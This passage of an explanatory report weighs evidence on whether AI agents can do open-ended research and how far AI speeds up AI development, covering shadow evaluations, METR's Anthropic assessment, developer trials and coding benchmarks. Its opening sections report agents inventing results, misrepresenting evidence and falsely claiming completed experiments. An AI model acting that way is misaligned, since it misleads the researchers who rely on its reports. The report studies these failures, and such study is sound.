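The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or misrepresented evidence to make a paper more convincing. Lee and colleagues' rubric also fails a paper when its text and code disagree by accident. If an agent changed a setting late in the project and did not update the text, the paper could fail on integrity even though the agent was not trying to mislead. Such mistakes could account for many of the 90 mismatches, but they are a poor explanation for claims about experiments that never took place.

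The tasks also gave agents different incentives to misreport their work. In a shadow evaluation, an agent could honestly report that its ideas had failed and still deliver a paper. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had long lists of required experiments, targets and files, so an agent that took a shortcut had to admit it or cover it up. Technical problems can create a similar incentive. In the MLR-Bench case that Chen and colleagues traced, the agent invented results after it couldn't get its experiment to run, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations solved nearly all their technical problems.

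Checking during the project may matter even more. The logs of the shadow evaluations contain five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents' work and caught all five before they reached the final draft. Lee and colleagues' agents also reviewed their own work, but their checks were often as weak as Fable 5's.

Kirgis and colleagues may also have been lucky. If Claude Opus 4.8 made false claims of completed work in 60% of its papers, as it did in *Into the Unknown*, there would be a 16% chance that two papers contained none. Applying an item-by-item integrity rubric to the code and logs from the shadow evaluations would show how much of the difference comes from the checks.

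### Objections and replies

Two projects are a very small sample. An agent that could write an acceptable paper 30% of the time, the median forecast, would still fail both 49% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on the pattern of failures, which recurred in two pilot runs, the two main runs and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with 15 projects per agent, an agent with a 10% chance of success on each would fail all of them about one time in five.

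The graders in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have biased them. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were bad enough for this not to matter, and they published the reviews so that other experts could disagree. The reviews list specific faults in the papers that anyone can check, such as an overly broad conclusion. Bias could still have lowered the scores somewhat, but only a very large bias would have given a good paper a score of 1.

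The researchers' expectations could also have influenced the study. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the essay that accompanied the study, acknowledges that the team is known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. The paper describes that position as doubt that runaway superintelligence is imminent. The team included collaborators with other views and wants "adversarial collaborators" in the core group for future evaluations.

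A better harness might have helped the agents. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the run with fewer restarts had the same kinds of failures. They also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness after the pilot runs, but it made sweeping changes in response to single incidents and did not fix the underlying problems. More reasoning did help, since pilot runs with reasoning turned off produced much worse papers.

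Giving agents more time seems less promising. Both main runs ended with time and money left over, and Lee and colleagues found that the same agent's results were, on average, no better on projects it worked on for longer. However, an agent may work longer on harder projects, which could hide a real benefit.

*Into the Unknown* has a different weakness, its strict scoring, which makes the agents look worse than they are. Lee and colleagues therefore also report how many papers met at least 90% of the items for each condition. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra passed integrity on 13 papers, completeness on eight and sufficiency on four, so at most four of its papers could have passed all three. Even under this looser rule, the best agent would fail most of the projects. The agents also knew every requirement in advance.

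Neither study has a human baseline. The two NeurIPS papers had months of work and far more computing behind them, and nobody gave other researchers six days and the same budget. Nobody has shown that a person can meet all the conditions in *Into the Unknown*. A good human paper might fail on completeness if its authors kept no dated plan. Some of the directions might also be impossible, since no one had pursued them before. Lee and colleagues could test their standards by grading the scientists' original papers with similar rubrics, as FrontierPhysics did.

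Newer models are clearly better. Claude Opus 4.8, which failed both shadow evaluations, met 60% of the direction-specific items in *Into the Unknown*, while Claude Opus 5.5 met 80%. But Opus 5.5 still did not complete any of the scientists' projects, even though it had beaten the expert solution on most problems in the Research Entrance Exam, where a program scored the work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They could not use Fable 5 as the research agent the first time because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

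## Evidence from AI at work in research and software

Anthropic restricts how outsiders can use Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI research, but its own researchers use its models for that work. Evidence from everyday use reflects some conditions that tests lack: people need the results, their instructions are incomplete, and nobody has removed the obstacles beforehand.

Evidence from real work is less controlled than evidence from tests. A company that makes faster progress than last year while using AI may also have hired better people or bought more computers, and nobody can rerun the year without AI. Much of the evidence also comes from AI companies, which have an interest in how it looks.

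### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR, the evaluation non-profit, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

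METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

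Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The newer, unreleased models make it much harder to defend explaining the rise as a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could explain it that way.

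The "twice as fast" claim also assumes that a point on the index means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Lewis disputes this assumption for all measures of AI capability. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to their ceilings as well.

METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added about 0.8, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the rest, among other passages. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

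Anthropic could redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled those points, though, because METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

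METR's independence has limits. It acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

Even so, the outside review revealed details that Anthropic's own report had left out. That report, published in August, described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The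 public statement was literally consistent with this figure but would have given most readers the wrong impression.

### Why "well-specified" matters

A well-specified task, with clear instructions and a clear standard for success, is easy to train for. Newsroom America explains that training is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Anthropic's models could therefore have improved twice as fast on the index but much more slowly at the decisions that agents got wrong in the shadow evaluations. METR itself considers the link between the index and broader ability uncertain.

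But building the new models is a large and untidy research project, unlike the well-specified tasks on which METR measured them. If AI help caused most of the acceleration, AI has contributed a great deal to real research, regardless of what the benchmarks leave out.

It did so alongside people. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might come soon. Owen's interviewees had expected something similar in 2024. An agent that chooses poor directions can still greatly increase the output of a researcher who chooses good ones, so the assessment is consistent with the rejected papers in the shadow evaluations. It is better evidence about researchers with AI than about AI alone.

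Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, as Campbell reported in September (*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The figure depends heavily on what counts as leading, which Anthropic decides for itself. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures.

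### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial can provide the comparison that a company's history lacks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first such trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI tools.

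The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had cut their time by about a fifth. They overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

The tools used in the first trial are now old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February, alongside the earlier result.

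| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, ten of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. METR still thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest, because the trial had lost many of the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

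A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five take nine hours each and the other five take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer leaves the second five out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

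METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. The time spent on a task had become harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was busy. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them.

Turning down paid work shows that developers value AI, but it is weaker evidence that AI makes them faster. Developers in the first trial believed they were working faster when they were not. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, which more people might agree to complete. It is also considering trials that assign each developer to work with or without AI throughout. This second design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit people willing to give up AI.

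### Code that a maintainer would accept

Writing code faster saves little time overall if someone else has to rewrite it. In an open-source project, a maintainer reviews each proposed change and decides whether to merge it (add it to the project). METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of tasks from its first trial. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review.

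METR found the problem again in March 2026. In its experiments, cited in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), models with high scores on SWE-bench and similar benchmarks often wrote changes that maintainers would not have accepted. Tests check what the code does when it runs, but maintainers also care whether a change follows the project's conventions, reuses existing code and comes with tests that would catch future mistakes.

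FrontierCode is a coding benchmark by Lu and colleagues at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier coding benchmark, so the agent has to work out much of what the maintainer wants. Some criteria are "blockers", which a solution must meet for a maintainer to merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and the rest receive a weighted share of the points.

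In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which implies about 87% on the easiest 50. Depending on which of these tasks they were describing, someone could fairly have said that even the best model scored 13% or that it usually wrote acceptable code.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October. It contrasts its tasks with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that asks for a faster version of a network-analysis program. The Terminal-Bench prompt states which features the agent can leave out, how to treat unusual inputs and how the hidden test will measure speed. FrontierCode 2.0 puts more weight on what a careful developer would infer. For example, if a prompt reports a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

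The change separated the models much more clearly.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from about ten points to 28. The new version also has larger tasks, so unstated requirements may not explain the whole increase. But *ARE-bench* found a similar pattern once its checklist covered a project's history.

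In November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. The share of solutions that maintainers would accept must be at least as high as the score, because an acceptable solution can still lose points for minor faults. If acceptable solutions earned 90% of the points on average, they would make up about 55% of all solutions.

The standard may also be stricter than the one real maintainers apply. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found subtle faults in the merged code. One of Cognition's agents also found a security hole in a project's merged code. Grading the merged code by the same criteria would show how often human developers meet them.

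Epoch AI looked at 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had AI models estimate how long each of their merged changes would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced changes estimated at more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier.

No engineer could do that much in a day by hand, so the rise suggests that AI was doing more of the work. Epoch AI treats the estimates only as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different. People who develop a coding agent are also likely to use one more than most engineers.

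### Self-reports and measured gains

Surveys can reach far more people than trials, including those who refuse to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

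These answers can both be right. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour, when doing it by hand would have taken two days. That is many times faster, but the researcher would probably never have built the display without AI, and the display may barely improve the project.

The reported speeds are still hard to reconcile with the trials. Even the most favourable end of the interval for the returning developers, a 38% cut in working time, makes someone only about 1.6 times as fast, while tripling the speed requires a 67% cut. Newer tools and the tasks missing from the second trial may account for much of the gap, but people's memories seem unreliable too. The median survey respondent thought that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when it was slowing down the experienced developers in METR's first trial.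 This isn't a direct contradiction, because the survey covered different people and was about value, but the developers in the trial made a similar mistake about how much AI was helping them.

Seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more in at least two answers. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic or too cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

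Small surveys inside AI companies are even less reliable. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. Anthropic's published surveys on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so a single answer could shift a result by more than five percentage points.

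By autumn 2026, Anthropic staff were informally reporting that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra argues that this fits METR's estimate that the overall pace of AI progress had only doubled. If better methods and more computing power had each contributed half of progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

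Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it took four to nine times as much at first and perhaps takes ten times as much by now, because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

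Ten is close to 12, but the agreement only modestly supports either number. If labour mattered more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate would take less than five times as much labour. METR also suspects that when Anthropic's staff are asked about productivity, they think of how long their current tasks would take without AI. That would count the full time needed to build every interactive display by hand, including those that nobody would have built that way.
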